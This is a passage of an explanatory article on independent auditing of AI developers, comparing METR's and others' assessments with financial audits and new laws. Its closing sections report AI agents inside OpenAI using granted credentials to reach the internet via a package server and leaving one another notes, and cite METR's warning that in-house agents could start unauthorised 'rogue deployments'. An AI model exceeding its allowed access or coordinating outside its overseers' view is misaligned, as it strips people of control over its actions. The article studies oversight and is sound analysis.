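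METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have established this from published documents.

But the public can't check METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make checking harder.

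His reason is plausible, though a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same one. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version of an audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That would let someone besides the auditor and the company's managers judge whether the redactions were fair.

### What makes an assessor independent?

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator that takes no fee could still lose this access, and it would then have little to offer its donors. But METR published critical findings about Anthropic in May and was working inside the company by August, so the criticism doesn't seem to have ended the relationship.

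A commercial firm has more to lose. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors must ask themselves whether clients will stop hiring them after an unfavourable report. A firm can also hardly be an independent judge of a company that may buy it, even if it behaves honestly. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

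Who controls an audit's scope may matter more than whether the assessor is paid. Even an honest, expert, unpaid assessor can produce a misleadingly favourable report if the company decides which training run she sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. A company could address it by letting assessors pick some of their samples and interviewees at random, much as a financial auditor picks invoices.

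Publication rights also differ a great deal:

| Work | What the company can redact | What the assessors can reveal about the redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information in the public summary | Nothing on their own authority |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
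| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

The terms of the monitoring review were the most restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, The Straits Times reports, and readers couldn't learn from the assessors whether anything important was missing. Apollo's terms are better, except that Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a point, so readers can at least know where to look.

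Companies once had even more discretion over which of the outside testers' findings to report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it included these findings in the documents accompanying its models "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

The Accord doesn't settle any of these questions. Desai complains that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, would probably gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do this work, but her criticism is still correct, and she concedes that firms like hers need technical help. Assessments need both accountants, who know how to test records and manage conflicts of interest, and organisations such as METR, which know how models misbehave.

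The field is also small enough that people move between the companies and their critics. *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's approach, discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for auditors who move in either direction. That's sensible, though it would shrink a small pool of experts. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

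### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October partly concerned this. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the message to remaining staff was clear,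 that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers after a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The investigation also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It hasn't published its evidence, saying employment matters are usually private.

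Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but it hasn't, since METR is one of the four assessors. But the new agreements limit which employees some assessors can speak to.

OpenAI needs clearer rules about what staff may share with assessors, whether or not the three mishandled secrets. Even if they didn't, honest staff need those rules to protect themselves. A written list of permitted topics would help, along with a person outside management who can quickly answer questions about it.

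### What financial audits have achieved

The US has more than two decades of experience with compulsory audits of internal controls. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more in 2000 from consulting for the company than from auditing it. The Act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it makes a committee of the board, rather than management, responsible for hiring the auditor.

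Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. It also requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion on those controls, but smaller companies are exempt from this second requirement.

That exemption has helped researchers estimate what the auditor's opinion is worth. Ge, Koester and McVay estimated in 2017 that exempt companies had saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that these companies lost $719 million in earnings because they failed to disclose and fix weak controls, and that a $935 million fall in their market value was delayed because investors didn't know about the weaknesses. These figures are fairly uncertain because they rely on a model to predict which companies had undisclosed weaknesses. Iliev's 2010 study of small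 companies was less favourable to section 404, finding that it made their reported earnings more cautious but reduced their market value on balance.

Financial auditors often gather too little evidence to support their opinions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Act set up to inspect auditors, found this problem in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The Board partly selects audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and the companies' accounts may still have been correct. But these auditors had detailed standards, long experience and licences they could lose. Assessors of AI developers have little of this, so they are unlikely to do better.

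Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body like the accounting board to inspect AI auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The accounting board's funding is also worth copying. The board charges listed companies a fee based on their size, and AI developers could likewise pay into a pool that funds auditors. No developer could then threaten to stop paying an auditor whose report it disliked.

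### What the law requires of developers

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside assessment. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The requirement covers model evaluations, not a company's risk management as a whole.

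California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, according to Ziosi.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of such organisations, wants governments to license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight the organisations could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' business. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the California bills. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would also use these organisations. Fathom helped draft the bill, which Representatives Lori Trahan and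 Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

Licences and registries help answer Desai's question about who is qualified. They don't by themselves give an auditor access to a developer's logs or staff, and most of the arguments about OpenAI's agreements have been over that access. A law modelled on section 404 would go further by requiring both management and an outside auditor to give an opinion every year. It would also need criteria for judging AI controls, like those financial auditors had for financial controls before the Act passed.

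### Weak criteria and unknown hazards

An auditor can apply weak criteria correctly and still approve a dangerous company. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean opinion in February 2023, two weeks before the bank collapsed. Accounting rules let the bank list bonds worth about $76 billion at about $91 billion because it said it would hold them until they matured. The notes to the accounts disclosed the difference. KPMG's opinion was about whether the accounts followed the rules, and a bank that follows them can still fail if too many depositors withdraw their money.

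The criteria for AI are much looser. xAI promises to go ahead only if risks are "determined to be acceptable". An auditor could confirm that somebody made this determination, when, and with which documents, but would have no basis for judging whether the risk was acceptable. Given a stated limit, such as no more than 0.25% of serious attempts getting through, the auditor could test whether it was met.

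Unknown hazards are harder to audit for, because better criteria for known hazards don't help detect them. An auditor who reviewed access to OpenAI's package server in mid-May 2026 would have found agents using credentials the company had given them. She would have recorded no exception, even though the agents were leaving one another notes. A larger sample wouldn't have changed this, since every run in it would have passed.

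Outsiders can still find dangers that nobody listed, if their task is open enough. In February and March 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with more access and editorial independence than in its earlier work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (roughly, running without the company's permission), but could not have made these deployments hard to shut down. METR published the report on 19 May, a week before OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet through the package server.

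The warning was right about the kind of danger but didn't identify the server, so nobody could have used it to fix the fault. Outsiders also share many of insiders' blind spots. When METR and Redwood Research later investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. If an assessor gives a committee both a clean opinion on its controls and a vague warning, the committee should spend its next meeting on the warning.
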